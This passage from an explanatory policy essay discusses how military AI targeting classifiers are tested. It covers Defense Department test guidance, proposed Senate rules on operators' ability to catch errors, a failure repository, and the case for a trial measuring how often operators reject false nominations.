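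Other parts of the manual would also suit a two-group trial. It calls for an independent set of test data that developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. The data must represent real operations, which could leave few ambiguous objects in the sample. But test plans must also give priority to conditions that may push the system outside its expected limits, and testers could cite that rule to justify adding confusers. The manual also requires a plan for spotting changes in the environment that might call for new tests. A rise in ambiguous objects from 10% to 30% would be such a change.

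The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing during development. That would be a convenient time to collect operators' blind judgements, since testers could compare them with the output of each new version of the classifier. But Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testing has concentrated on the technology and not on how it is integrated with operators.

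Congress has considered stricter rules. Bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) would have the military deploy AI so that human operators "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors". Checking that ability for a targeting classifier would mean measuring how often operators catch its errors. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would set testing criteria for autonomous weapons and military AI, require records of how systems select targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

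Reports on systems in use seldom include the number of nominations that operators reject. The repository would supply much of this missing data if it counted a rejected false nomination as a near miss. It still could not include false nominations that operators confirmed and nobody discovered, or show what the operators would have decided without the label. Only a trial could provide that information, and the office that the draft would put in charge of testing faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds.
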